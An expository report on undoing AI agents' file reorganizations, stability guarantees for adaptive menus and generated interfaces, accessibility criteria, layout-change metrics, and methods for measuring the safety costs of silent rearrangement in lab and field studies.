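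Rollback has received little attention in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that only 27, or 6 percent, included any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 describe mechanisms that only correct an agent's stored facts or undo a half-finished task, and even fewer works cover reversing effects in the outside world. The survey covers agents' memories, permissions and other lasting records, so it doesn't measure how many file-sorting products have an undo button.

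### Undoing 400 moves

Suppose an agent moves 400 files and the user accepts the result. Over the next week, the user edits 30 of the files and gives a client access to five others, which the client downloads. The user then asks for an undo. The outcome depends on the mechanism:

| Mechanism | 30 edited files | 5 shared files | 365 other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of moves | Return with the edits | Return, but the client keeps the copies | Return |
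| Snapshot of the whole disk | Return without the edits | Return, but the client keeps the copies | Return |
| Snapshot that restores only unchanged files | Stay in the new folders with the edits | Return, but the client keeps the copies | Return |
| Compensating action | No effect | The user can withdraw access and ask the client to delete the copies | No effect |

The log works best because moving a file changes its location while editing it changes its contents, so the software can reverse the move and keep the edits. Restoring the whole-disk snapshot undoes both. If each edit took ten minutes, the user loses five hours of work and everything else they saved that week.

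Restoring only the files that haven't been edited since the reorganization protects the edits but splits the collection. If the user has edited 30 of 400 moved files, the other 370 return to their old folders while those 30 stay in the new ones, a layout the user has never seen. Before undoing a move, the system should therefore check whether the file has been moved again, not whether its contents have changed.

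The log is not enough to undo a reorganization if the agent also rewrote the files, for example to correct links between them. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits on four small text files that had since been changed again. Restoring a snapshot erased the later work every time. A *three-way merge*, which compares the original with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when they were in separate paragraphs. When the agent's edit and the later work had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

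Staging would have helped only if the user had rejected the moves while they were still staged. The real files would then never have moved, and any edits made in the meantime would be safe. Judging by how YoloFS works, a staged move should keep edits the user makes while it awaits approval, because it refers to the original file. But if the agent has rewritten the file, committing the changes would replace the user's version with the agent's.

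Even with a log of the moves, undoing them can conflict with the user's later work. If the user has saved a new "budget.xlsx" on the desktop, where a moved file of the same name used to be, moving the old file back would overwrite the new one. If the user has given a client access to files through the new folder, moving a file out of that folder may end the client's access to it. The user shared those files on purpose, so the system should preserve the client's access or ask the user first.

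### A requirement for undo

An undo should restore the original folder, name and access settings of each file the system moved, without reversing later changes by people or other programs. If restoring a file would conflict with a later change, the system should leave the file where it is and ask the user what to do. The user should be able to undo the move of one file, a group of files or all of them.

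Undoing the moves should remain possible for 13 months, the same period that the markers in the old folders last. Storage doesn't justify a shorter limit, because even at a kilobyte per move, the records of 400 moves take up only 0.4 megabytes. Restoring files that the system deleted or overwrote requires full copies, which take up more space, so a 30-day limit may be reasonable for those files if the system states it before acting.

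A tester can check this with the 400 files, including the conflict over "budget.xlsx". Before the undo, the tester records a *checksum* for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they change. Afterwards, 399 files should be in their old folders with the same checksums. The older "budget.xlsx" should still be in "Finance" and appear in a list of conflicts, and the newer one should be unchanged on the desktop. The client should still be able to open all five shared files.

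The tester then starts again from the same point and undoes the moves of only the 48 invoices. The other 352 files must stay where they are. Finally, the tester repeats the full undo on the last day of the 13 months. The system fails if the undo loses any edit or reports a file as restored when it is somewhere else.

### Does easy undo invite careless changes?

Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) found that people planned more and solved a sliding puzzle in fewer moves when the undo step was harder to use. They saw a similar effect in an office task when the system made people wait after each action. So a user who knows that one click reverses everything may accept 400 moves without reading the list.

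Agents may become careless too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy recovery lets an agent guess and fail more often. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that users may have less reason to monitor their agents, and suggests insurance terms as a possible remedy.

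But the people solving the puzzle had to undo their own mistakes, whereas in a silent reorganization a difficult undo would penalize the user for the software's mistakes. It is better to add effort before the move, by asking the user to review the risky files, and to keep the undo easy.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that each rollback permanently affect how far others trust the agent. For example, a product could lose permission to move files without asking once the user has undone two of its last ten reorganizations. Some undos would only mean that the user had changed their mind, but the penalty is mild, since the product could still suggest moves.

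To test whether the promise of an undo makes users careless, the tester can run the preview test with the misplaced tax return and tell only half of the users that they can undo everything later. If fewer people in that half refuse the move, the promise has made them less careful. The promise would also be misleading for that move, because a colleague may read the tax return before anyone moves it back.

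## Promises about what will stay in place

A *stability guarantee* is a testable promise about what a system will not move, or about how much and how often it may move things. It limits reorganization in advance, whereas an undo can only repair it afterward. "No command you have used 50 times will move unless you agree" is a guarantee, because a tester can use a command 50 times and check whether it moves without their agreement. "We limit disruptive changes" does not qualify, because nobody can tell when the system has broken it.

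### Four kinds of stability

A promise that a menu will "stay the same" has to specify what about it stays the same. Vanderdonckt, Bouzit and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring a Design Space of Graphical Adaptive Menus*, distinguish four kinds of stability:

| Kind | What stays constant | A design that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Position and orientation | Sorting items by how often the user selects them |
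| Physical | Size and shape | Enlarging the likely items |
| Format | Lightness, colour and texture | Showing the likely items in bold |
| Temporal | Motion | Making the other items fade in |

Spatial stability matters most for practised clicks, but it does not prevent every error. Vanderdonckt and colleagues describe a phone menu that first shows the likely items in a small window over the full list. The window soon fades, and the list underneath never changes. People still made errors because the two lists overlapped.

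They also describe the *gapped menu*, an attempt to fix Office's short menus. It too hides unlikely items, but it leaves blank spaces where they belong, so nothing shifts when the full menu opens. In an experiment, it was faster than the Office design but slower than an ordinary menu. Keeping the positions fixed recovered only part of the lost time, probably because people still had to open the full menu to reach a hidden item.

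### Six promises

The most protective promise is that the system will copy familiar items and never move them. Everything the user has learned about where things are remains true, and in the toolbar experiments people liked this design. But copying can't tidy a workspace. If an assistant copies the 20 most useful files from a crowded desktop into a new folder, the desktop stays just as crowded. The copies also no longer match the originals if the user edits only one of them, so the system should create shortcuts instead. The promise also doesn't protect people who come to rely on a copy. After two months of clicking a command in the extra toolbar, a user may know that location better than the original, and removing the copy would then disrupt them as much as a move would.

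A system can instead confine its changes to a marked area, such as a strip at the top of a menu. This keeps everything else in place and shows people where to expect changes, but only a few items fit. The promise fails if the system moves items into the area from the rest of the menu, as Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive split menus did, or if the area grows and pushes other items down. The layout inside the area can still use people's knowledge of where items are in the full menu. Vanderdonckt and colleagues tested a *cloud menu* for phones, which arranges the predicted items in a circle to match their positions in the full menu. Compared with an ordinary menu and an adaptive list, it reduced selection times and errors when the predictions were right and did no harm when they were wrong.

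Pins let users decide what must stay put. The Windows XP Start menu combined pinned programs with ones the system chose, and Vanderdonckt and colleagues propose a similar *pushpin menu*, which lets people lock a promoted item in place. The system can still rearrange everything else. But pins protect only people who use them. *Say It or Grab It?* cites research by Banovic and colleagues in which people customized software substantially more often when it showed them the options at a relevant moment. A program could therefore offer a pin once someone has opened the same folder ten times. It should also make clear whether pinning a folder keeps the files inside it from moving.

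Under a promise to keep relative order, items may shift but must stay in the same sequence. This helps people who remember an item by its neighbours, and it allows a layout to scale when a window changes size. It rules out sorting by predicted need, but it still allows the system to insert new items between familiar ones. Office 2000 did this, and people lost their place even though the commands stayed in order. The telephone directory that Witten and colleagues built also kept its order but worked well, probably because that order was alphabetical. Relative order is therefore a strong promise for alphabetical or dated lists and a weak one for toolbars.

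Another option is to limit changes to one per stated period, such as a month. People then have time to learn each new layout, although the layout may lag behind their work. How much this helps depends on how often they use an item. With the settings that Hui and colleagues used, moving a well-known command to the top of a menu pays off if it saves 0.13 seconds at each of the next 50 uses. A command that someone selects once a week gets only about four uses before the next monthly change, so each use would have to save

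2.58 × 0.859 / 3.52 = 0.63 seconds

A move from tenth place to first saves only 0.25 by the earlier estimate. A command used weekly would take almost a year to reach 50 uses, and one used once a year could be in a new place every time. A better promise would be based on uses as well as days, so that an item can't move again until the user has selected it 50 times. It should also limit the size of each change, or the system could delay a month's moves and make them all in one night.

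*Living Dashboards* (An, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related choice for dashboards, the screens of charts that people use to monitor data. Changes between sessions don't interrupt anyone's work, but returning users still have to recognize what has changed.

Finally, the system can promise to ask before it moves anything the user knows well. This prevents the moves that slow people down the most, but it adds interruptions and the risk of approval fatigue. The system must also estimate what the user knows. In the model by Hui and colleagues, a mental model strength of 0.9 falls below 0.04 after the user has selected 30 other items. A program with that setting would soon stop asking about an emergency command, even if the user had rehearsed it the day before. Basing the decision on the highest strength the user has ever reached for that item would be safer.

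Usage records also miss things that people only look at. An and colleagues built a dashboard that shrank neglected charts, judging neglect by clicks and pointer movements. When people compared several charts, they mostly read them without using the pointer, so the system shrank charts they were still using.

A tester could check the six promises as follows, using simulated dates so that a year of use takes only minutes:

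| Promise | Test |
|---|---|
| The system copies familiar items and never moves them | After every change, look for each item in its old place |
| Changes stay inside a marked area | Compare the positions of everything outside the area before and after 100 changes |
| Pinned items stay fixed | Pin an item, use only its neighbours for a month, and check its position |
| Items keep their relative order | Compare lists from before and after a change, and look for any pair that has swapped |
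| Changes come at most once a month | Run a year of use, and check that every two changes are at least a month apart |
| Well-learned items move only with consent | Select a command 50 times, ignore it for six months, and see whether the system asks before moving it |

Some systems make the weaker promise not to remove anything. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes DOMSteer, a browser extension in which an AI agent changes a live web page to help the user. The agent can add explanations, alter the look of buttons and rearrange parts of the page, all reversibly, but it never deletes anything. Twelve people finished their tasks 25 percent faster with DOMSteer than with a chat-based assistant, and got 100 percent of them right instead of 91.7 percent. An assistant can therefore be useful without removing controls. But an assistant that keeps this promise could still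 move a button to a place where a regular user of the page would not look.

### Ephemeral adaptation

*Ephemeral adaptation* helps users find likely items faster without moving any items. Findlater and colleagues applied the technique to menus of 16 items. When a menu opened, three items that the system predicted from recent and frequent use appeared immediately. The other 13 started in the same light grey as the background and darkened in ten steps over half a second. They were legible within about a tenth of a second, but the predicted items stood out for most of the half-second.

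The technique relies on a finding from perception research that people's eyes go first to an item that appears suddenly, even if nobody told them to look for it. An item that appears gradually does not attract attention in this way. People can ignore a sudden appearance if they already know where they want to look, so the effect should not distract experts.

In an early version, the remaining items all appeared suddenly after 25 to 100 milliseconds. A pilot test with four people showed no sign that this saved time, and three of the four preferred an ordinary menu. The researchers then switched to a gradual fade and tested it in two experiments with 24 people each.

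The first experiment compared fades of 250 and 500 milliseconds with an ordinary menu. When the system's predictions were 79 percent accurate, only the longer fade produced a significant gain in speed, and at 50 percent accuracy the gain disappeared. But when the system failed to predict the item people needed, they found it faster in the ordinary menu.

The second experiment used only the higher accuracy and added a menu that highlighted the predicted items in light purple. The ephemeral menu was significantly faster than both others, and the highlighted menu was no faster than the ordinary one. Even so, 12 people liked the highlighted menu best, 8 preferred the ephemeral menu and 4 preferred the ordinary one.

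People made errors in 2.0 percent of selections with the ephemeral menu, 2.2 percent with highlighting and 2.3 percent with the ordinary menu. With about 6,000 selections per menu, this is good evidence that the fade did not cause many extra misclicks, but the experiment could not have detected a rare, serious error. In the first experiment, error rates ranged from 1.9 to 2.5 percent in the group with accurate predictions and from 0.5 to 1.0 percent in the other group. The groups had different people, so the gap doesn't show that accurate predictions cause errors.

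An ephemeral menu keeps every item in its place, so a practised click still reaches the right command, provided the menu accepts clicks on items that are still fading in. It doesn't shorten the pointing distance, as moving an item would. Because the fade-in happens when something opens, the technique would suit a folder window but not a toolbar that is always on the screen. Vanderdonckt and colleagues add that it works poorly on phones, where a long menu doesn't fit on one screen and people may have to scroll to a predicted item.

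Participants spent less than 11 minutes with each menu and knew in advance how it worked. The labels also changed between the two rounds with each menu, so the results mainly apply to people who are still searching for items. Someone who already knows every position would gain little from the fade, but it wouldn't make that knowledge useless as a silent move would.

### When every screen is new

Some software has no fixed layout to protect, because a language model generates a new screen for each request. In that case the system can still keep to the user's way of organizing the material. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Maru*, describe a chat-based system that carries four kinds of rule from one screen to the next. Someone looking for an apartment might establish these:

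- **Partition:** which items belong together, such as apartments in the same neighbourhood.
- **Hierarchy:** what belongs under what, such as the price and commute listed under each apartment.
- **Order:** what comes first, such as a short journey to work before a low rent.
- **Vocabulary:** what the user's terms mean, such as "affordable" for anything under $1,800 a month.

Maru derives these rules from what people type and what they do on the screen. For example, dragging an apartment into a new column called "Strong candidates" changes a partition rule. At the next request, a language model selects the stored rules that seem relevant. It uses the partition and hierarchy rules to choose a layout, such as tabs or a table, and all four kinds of rules to fill it in. People can view, edit and delete the rules in a panel.

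Twelve people did one task with Maru and another with a version that had no rules but received a record of their earlier actions. They approved or rejected each screen. With Maru, the approval rate fell from 74 percent in the first half of a session to 61 percent in the second. Without the rules, it fell from 71 to 33 percent. The drop with Maru was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large drop.

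With the rules, people also needed fewer attempts to get a screen they were satisfied with, 5.6 on average compared with 7.8. Without them, some people pasted in their old requests and added to them. When one participant asked for activities to go into an existing calendar, the system made a new one instead.

The rules caused problems when the task changed. One participant switched from choosing a doctoral programme to looking at research labs and rejected three screens in a row. Each screen still followed five or six rules from a comparison of living costs, including a "Housing" group. Across the study, people rejected 23 percent of screens that used rules from another topic, compared with 18 percent of screens that used only relevant rules. The difference is modest, and people may reject more screens after changing topic for other reasons.

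The average number of rules in force also rose, from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last, partly because the system added its own rules with each new screen. The two participants with the most rules, 194 and 198, approved only 33 and 50 percent of their screens, the lowest rates in the study. Kim and colleagues suggest tying rules to a task and letting them expire.

Few participants managed these rules deliberately. Of the 838 rules that came from users, only 29 came from the panel, and most of the rest came from actions such as sorting or deleting items. People may therefore not know which rules the system is following, even when it follows them exactly. However, participants accepted 88 of the 94 rules they explicitly judged.

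Maru's promise covers how information is organized but not where it appears. Apartments shown on a map can reappear in a table with the same groups and terms, but with every item in a new position. Kim and colleagues measured whether people approved of the screens, not how quickly they found something they had seen before. A system could follow all four kinds of rule and still prevent people from learning where anything is, so regular tasks also need a fixed layout.

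### What the accessibility rules demand

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes web accessibility guidelines known as WCAG, and two of their criteria come close to guaranteeing stability. One, explained in W3C's *Consistent Navigation*, belongs to AA, the middle of three conformance levels. It requires navigation that appears on several pages of a website to keep the same relative order on each, unless the user changes it. This helps people with low vision, who may magnify the screen until they see only a small part of it and use page edges and other visual cues to find what they need.

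The criterion has the same weakness as any promise of relative order. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *3. Understandable*, a site can add or remove links between the existing ones and still comply. A website with menus like those of Office 2000 could therefore pass.

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.2.5 Change on Request (Level AAA)* explains a criterion, set at the strictest level, that allows major changes, called *changes of context*, only when the user requests them or can turn them off. One of W3C's examples is a page with an "Update now" button instead of automatic updates. The aim is to avoid confusing people who may not notice a change, including those who are blind or have some cognitive disabilities.

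This would restrict silent reorganization more than the rule on navigation does, but it has two gaps. An off switch is enough to comply, even though people who don't know about a change have no reason to look for it. W3C also notes that a dynamic menu counts as a change of context only if it also alters something such as the keyboard focus or the meaning of the page.

The rule on consistent navigation hardly applies outside the web. W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* finds that most WCAG criteria suit other software with few or no changes. But W3C's *DNOTE wcag2ict 20230815* (2023), a draft of that guidance, treats a whole program as equivalent to one web page. The navigation criterion then covers only sets of programs, which the draft calls extremely rare, and not the menus within a single program. W3C's *14 wcag2ict minutes*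 (2026) show that the group was still considering this wording in May 2026. In Austria, digitalbarrierefrei.at's *Kriterien für Apps (ab Ende 2026)* lists consistent navigation as a criterion from which apps are exempt.

A desktop assistant that moves a user's commands or files can therefore satisfy the rule on navigation without keeping anything in place.

### The case against strict guarantees

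A layout that suits 40 files may not suit 400. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 seconds per item used earlier, a newcomer's search time rises from 4 seconds to 40, while the time for someone who knows where a file is rises only from 0.53 seconds to 0.86. In a shared folder, a strict guarantee therefore favors long-standing team members over anyone who joins later. The long-standing members would also have to approve a better arrangement, even though they need it least.

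Work also changes. An and colleagues argue that dashboards become irrelevant when people stop asking the questions they were designed to answer. Of the four dashboard users and builders they interviewed, one estimated that about 70 percent of the dashboards built were not in active use, and another estimated about 20 percent. But the interviewees also blamed poor data and lack of training for the lack of use, and one kept unused dashboards as a reference library. Lack of use is therefore weak evidence that people want something moved or removed.

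A frozen layout can mislead people as well as slow them down. If last year's sales target still has the largest chart on a dashboard, a new manager may mistake it for the current one. A folder called "Current contracts" becomes misleading if expired contracts have to stay in it.

A strict rule can even hide important information. *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a dashboard that lets users mark each health measure as liked or disliked. The language model that redraws the dashboard must always leave out disliked measures, regardless of any other information it has about the user. This keeps users from repeatedly seeing charts they have rejected. But if someone dismisses a measure as dull and later develops a condition that makes it important, the rule still keeps it off the screen.

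As a compromise, An and colleagues built a dashboard that shrinks and fades neglected charts but keeps them in place and leaves the freed space empty. It adds or removes a chart only with the user's approval. Five of the six people who tried it thought it was better than a static dashboard, though none of them had used a static version in the study. The participants rated it highly for control and for how well they understood the changes. They were divided on the shrinking, and only three thought it suited the way they worked.

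Comparing charts caused the most trouble. Two participants had to zoom in with their browser to read shrunken charts, and one wanted to rearrange the charts by hand, which the system did not allow. The experiment exaggerated the problem by halving a chart's score after every 45 seconds without use. By the researchers' formula, a chart with the maximum score would fade to about 30 percent visibility in three minutes, which would take hours or days in real use. Still, a system that keeps every item in place can make the items harder to use by resizing them.

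These objections justify letting guarantees end, but not silently. When a folder has outgrown its arrangement, or nobody has used a pinned item for a year, the system can propose a change and leave everything where it is until someone agrees. For a shared folder, that decision should include people who joined recently. Emergency controls need stricter treatment, because they normally go unused for long periods, and this does not mean they are in the wrong place. They should move only after the people who rely on them have rehearsed with the new layout.

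## How to measure the safety costs

A system can meet all its stability guarantees and still cause harm through the changes those guarantees allow. To measure this harm, a developer can first estimate from usage logs which familiar items a change would move, then test the change in a laboratory, and finally compare people who have the change with people who don't. This order makes sense because log estimates require almost no resources, while field comparisons detect harm only after it has happened to someone.

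### Before release: what a change would move

An adaptive program already records what people use, so the developer can apply a proposed change to those records before anyone sees it. The model by Hui and colleagues then gives a disruption time for each item, and the *expected disruption* per selection is

*E* = Σ *p*ₖ*D*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of the user's selections that go to item *k* and *D*ₖ is the disruption time for that item. Hui and colleagues also count *strong moves*, which are moves of items with a strength above 0.4. They chose 0.4 because it was the median strength in their first experiment, so it is a convenient cut-off and not a natural boundary between knowing a location and not knowing it.

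Suppose an update to a mail program would move three commands that one user knows. The figures for use and strength are invented, and the table leaves out the items that these moves displace:

| Command | Share of selections | Strength | Change | Disruption time | Contribution to *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 20% | 0.90 | Swap with item above | 1.44 s | 0.288 s |
| Archive | 5% | 0.66 | Move to top | 1.89 s | 0.095 s |
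| Recall message | 0.02% | 0.90 | Hide | 8.33 s | 0.002 s |

The expected disruption is 0.38 seconds per selection just after the update. "Recall message" contributes less than half a percent of that, although it has by far the longest delay and the user needs it within seconds of sending a message to the wrong person. Counting strong moves helps a little because it weights all three commands equally. But the developer should also list every command that prevents or repairs harm and review any change to it, however rarely people use it.

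These calculations work only for menus. Nobody has fitted similar lines for folders, so when the system is about to move files, the developer can only count those that the user opens regularly, those that other people use, and those that a script opens by path.

### Stability scores for web pages and diagrams

Web developers already have a widely used stability score. web.dev's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)* explains how a browser calculates it when visible elements change position between one displayed frame and the next:

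layout shift score = impact fraction × distance fraction

The impact fraction is the share of the visible page that the moving elements cover, counting both their old and new positions. The distance fraction is the furthest that any of them moves, divided by the page's visible width or height, whichever is larger. If an element that fills half the screen moves down by a quarter of the screen's height, its old and new positions together cover three-quarters of the screen, and the score is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

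The browser groups layout shifts that occur less than a second apart into windows of up to five seconds and adds up the scores in each window. CLS is the largest total during the visit. A score of up to 0.1 is good, and one above 0.25 is poor. web.dev advises sites to achieve a good score on at least 75 percent of page loads.

Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS) is a poor measure of silent reorganization, though it suits pages that jump just before someone clicks. It compares successive frames, so a menu that changes overnight scores zero the next morning. Developers can exclude shifts within half a second of a click or keystroke, but this would also exclude a menu that rearranges itself immediately after each selection. An element can also slide across the screen without affecting the score if the page moves it with a CSS transform.

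The score also depends on how much of the screen is affected and how far things move, not on the consequences. In web.dev's example, a sudden shift makes someone confirm a large order they meant to cancel. Suppose the "Confirm" and "Cancel" buttons each fill 0.5 percent of the screen and trade places across a tenth of its width. The score is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a hundredth of the limit for a good page.

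Researchers who draw *graphs*, diagrams of items joined by lines, have measures that compare two layouts no matter how much time passes between them. They want a redrawn diagram to preserve the viewer's *mental map*, meaning their memory of where things are. Bridgeman and Tamassia (2000), in *Difference Metrics for Interactive Orthogonal Graph Drawing Algorithms*, define many such measures, and Chen, Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in *Node Overlap Removal Algorithms*, review 21 measures of how a layout changes. Four of them are easy to apply to a workspace with *n* items, where item *i* moves from position *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ′ and *d* is the distance between two points:

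- **Share moved:** the number of items that moved, divided by *n*.
- **Average distance:** Σ *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ′) / *n*. Bridgeman and Tamassia also divide by the spacing of the grid, so that the result is in grid units.
- **Relative distance:** Σ |*d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) − *d*(*p*ᵢ′, *p*ⱼ′)| / *n*(*n* − 1), summed over all ordered pairs. This is the average change in how far apart two items are.
- **Order inversions:** the number of pairs that swapped order, divided by the largest possible number. That is *n*(*n* − 1) for a diagram, where pairs can swap both horizontally and vertically, and half as many for a menu with one column.

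Applied to a menu of 20 items, they give very different results:

| Change | Share moved | Average distance | Relative distance | Order inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth item swaps with the ninth | 10% | 0.1 places | 0.19 places | 0.5% |
| Tenth item moves to the top | 50% | 0.9 places | 1.16 places | 4.7% |
| A new item at the top pushes all 20 down | 100% | 1.0 places | 0 | 0 |

The new item is the worst change when measured by share moved, but it doesn't register as a change in relative distance or order. People cope well when a layout moves as a unit, which favours the last two measures. For the same reason, Bridgeman and Tamassia line up the two drawings before measuring distance. Chen and colleagues correct for shifting and scaling but not for rotation, because people may not recognize a rotated map.

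*Orthogonal ordering* measures whether items stay above, below, left or right of one another as before. *A Constant Factor Approximation for Orthogonal Order Preserving Layout Adjustment* (2015) mentions a study of how similar two drawings seemed to people, in which this measure ranked highest. But a layout that looks similar to the old one can still be hard to use, as the menus of Office 2000 showed.

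Whether a preserved mental map helps depends on the task. *Mental Map Preservation Helps User Orientation in Dynamic Graphs* describes earlier experiments on reading diagrams, in which preserving the map made no significant difference or even did harm when items overlapped. In those experiments, colour already highlighted the items that mattered. In the paper's own experiment, people had to find a location or a route themselves, and they were significantly faster and made fewer errors when the mental map was preserved. This result is more relevant here because someone looking for a file has no highlight to go by.

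*New Quality Metrics for Dynamic Graph Drawing* (2020) adds *change faithfulness*, the principle that movement on the screen should be proportional to the change in the data. In a workspace, one new receipt should not cause the software to refile 200 old ones. A developer could check this by dividing the number of old items moved by the number of new items added.

None of these scores accounts for what the user knows or what each item does. Swapping two commands that nobody uses scores the same as swapping "Save draft" and "Send to all". The scores can show that one version of a feature changes the layout more than another, but only a test with people can show whether the changes cause errors.

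### In the laboratory: surprise people who know the layout

Standard experiments on adaptive interfaces don't measure safety costs. In their 2008 toolbar experiment, for example, Gajos and colleagues did not report errors. They reported median times for individual buttons, which were 1.86 seconds at the lower prediction accuracy and 1.70 at the higher. A median hardly changes if one selection in 20 goes badly wrong, so a safety test has to record failures separately.

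A safety test also needs participants with habits to disrupt. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020) describes studies that let people form interface habits and then disrupted those habits, one with 19 people in a laboratory and one with 18 who received notification dialogs in daily life. A similar test of a mail program could have participants use it for half an hour a day until their times stop improving and they can point to each command with its label hidden. The software would then rearrange the layout overnight for two groups. One would get a notice and markers, the other would get neither, and a third group would keep the old layout.

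Researchers can measure the harm from rearrangement by comparing users whose workspace is silently rearranged with users whose workspace stays the same. Comparing the first group with users who are told about the changes shows how much of that harm comes from the silence. Participants should agree beforehand that the software may change during the study, without learning when, and the researchers should explain everything at the end.

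Some tasks must make a wrong choice expensive. For example, participants might send invented test results to invented patients and lose a quarter of their bonus if the results go to a mailing list. Other tasks should depend on something nobody mentions, such as a warning that the software has filed in a different folder. The researchers then record five things:

| Measure | How to record it | What can distort it |
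|---|---|---|
| Wrong-target errors | Log each wrong action and check whether the item now sits where the intended one used to be | A single total mixes these errors with ordinary slips |
| Missed items | Count the people who never act on the warning | Any hint that there is something to find |
| Time to notice | Time from the wrong action to the first attempt to stop or correct it | An average that leaves out people who never notice |
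| Recovery time | Time from noticing until everything is as it should be | People who wrongly believe they have fixed the problem |
| Misplaced confidence | Share of wrong actions that the person was sure were right | Questions that alert people to the change |

Reports should give the share of people who have noticed a mistake after ten seconds, a minute and a day, rather than the average time to notice. If eight of ten people notice after ten seconds and two never do, an average of ten seconds leaves out those two and describes only the mistakes that did the least harm.

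Confidence is the hardest of these to measure. Asking about moves during the test, as Hui and colleagues did, teaches participants to expect them. Gajos and colleagues avoided measuring predictability directly during the tasks, partly because it might have affected performance. Researchers could instead wait until the end of the session, replay a mixture of right and wrong actions to participants, and ask how sure they had been of each. Participants may misremember, but the questions can't affect what they did.

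A test can surprise each participant only once, because people who discover one moved command start checking the others. Only the first encounter resembles a silent change at work, so a participant can make hundreds of selections and still provide just one observation of the kind the test most needs.

### How many selections a test needs

Suppose people choose the wrong item in 2 percent of selections with the old layout, and a researcher wants to detect an increase to 3 percent. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for the number of observations each group needs:

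*m* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)] / (*P*₁ − *P*₂)² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two error rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If every selection is independent, the last bracket equals 1 and

*m* = 2.8² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 selections per group

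Selections by the same person are not independent, because some people are more careless than others. The last bracket, called the *design effect*, corrects for this, where *n* is the number of selections per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between people. With 100 selections each and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each group then needs about 11,400 selections from 114 people, compared with 38 people without the correction.

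Asking each person to make more selections does little to reduce the number of people needed. At 1,000 selections each, a group still needs 81 people, and further selections can't bring that below 77. Having everyone use both layouts would normally reduce the number, but habits from one layout carry over to the other, and a person who has already been surprised by a change won't be surprised in the same way again.

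Rare errors are impractical to measure in a laboratory. Detecting an increase from one serious error in 10,000 selections to two takes about 235,000 independent selections per group. But the first use of a moved command may go wrong much more often than an average selection. If the error rate on that first use rises from 5 to 25 percent, the formula gives only 47 people per group, each contributing one observation. The formula is less reliable with so few errors, so a careful researcher would recruit more. A laboratory test can therefore measure the risk of error when people first use a moved command, but researchers need field data to measure how often people encounter moved commands.

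### In the field: who gets the change, and when

The most informative way to release a feature is to choose at random who gets it. In a *staggered release*, groups receive it on different dates in random order, so the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. A *holdout* group keeps the old layout throughout.

Randomizing individuals doesn't work for shared folders, because moving a file for one person moves it for everyone. The developer has to randomize whole teams instead. Colleagues also tend to behave alike, so the same formula applies with teams in place of people, and a trial in five large teams may provide very little information.

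The order of a staggered release matters because risk varies widely between settings. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* reports the hospital trial that compared a limit of one open patient record with a limit of four. Wrong-patient errors occurred in about 185 of every 100,000 inpatient ordering sessions but only 8 of every 100,000 outpatient sessions. If a hospital released a new feature to its outpatient clinics first and compared them with its inpatient wards, the feature would seem to prevent nearly all of these errors. The analysis therefore has to compare each group with similar groups on the same dates.

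The same trial shows how a large study can still miss an effect. Errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the stricter limit and in 88.0 without it. But clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2 percent of their sessions, so the two groups mostly worked the same way. If having several records open raised the risk by 30 percent and sessions were otherwise equally risky, the overall rate would have risen by only about 10 percent (0.338 × 30), which the trial's confidence interval does not rule out. A trial of a rearranged workspace should therefore record how often people needed something that had moved, as well as who had the feature.

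Comparisons with a holdout group can mislead too. Right after the release, the holdout group has the advantage of a familiar layout. That advantage shrinks as the other users learn the new one, so a one-week trial exaggerates the cost. A three-month trial may miss tasks that people do once a year. And if the analysis drops people who switched the feature off, it leaves out those the feature troubled most.

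Where randomization is impossible, researchers can compare errors before and after a change. *Effect of number of open charts* (2018) did this in an emergency department that changed the number of records clinicians could have open from four to two, and later back to four. Neither change made a significant difference to the number of wrong-patient drug orders that clinicians caught. Switching in both directions strengthens the comparison, because an unrelated event is less likely to coincide with both changes. This is less useful for studying a rearranged workspace, since restoring the old layout does not bring back users' familiarity with it.

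Researchers also need a way to count errors. Voluntary reports can reveal unexpected kinds of harm, but their number depends on how willing people are to report, so it can rise after a training course even if errors fall. Spector and colleagues describe an automatic method that avoids this bias by looking for orders that a clinician cancels and quickly places again. It counts *near misses*, errors that someone caught in time, which can be up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient.

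Spector and colleagues check what such a pattern means by telephoning clinicians within six hours and asking open questions about what happened. They investigated 151 events that looked like orders with the wrong frequency, such as twice a day instead of once, and 130 were real errors of that kind. The rest included changes between equally good options and changes prompted by new information, such as a laboratory result.

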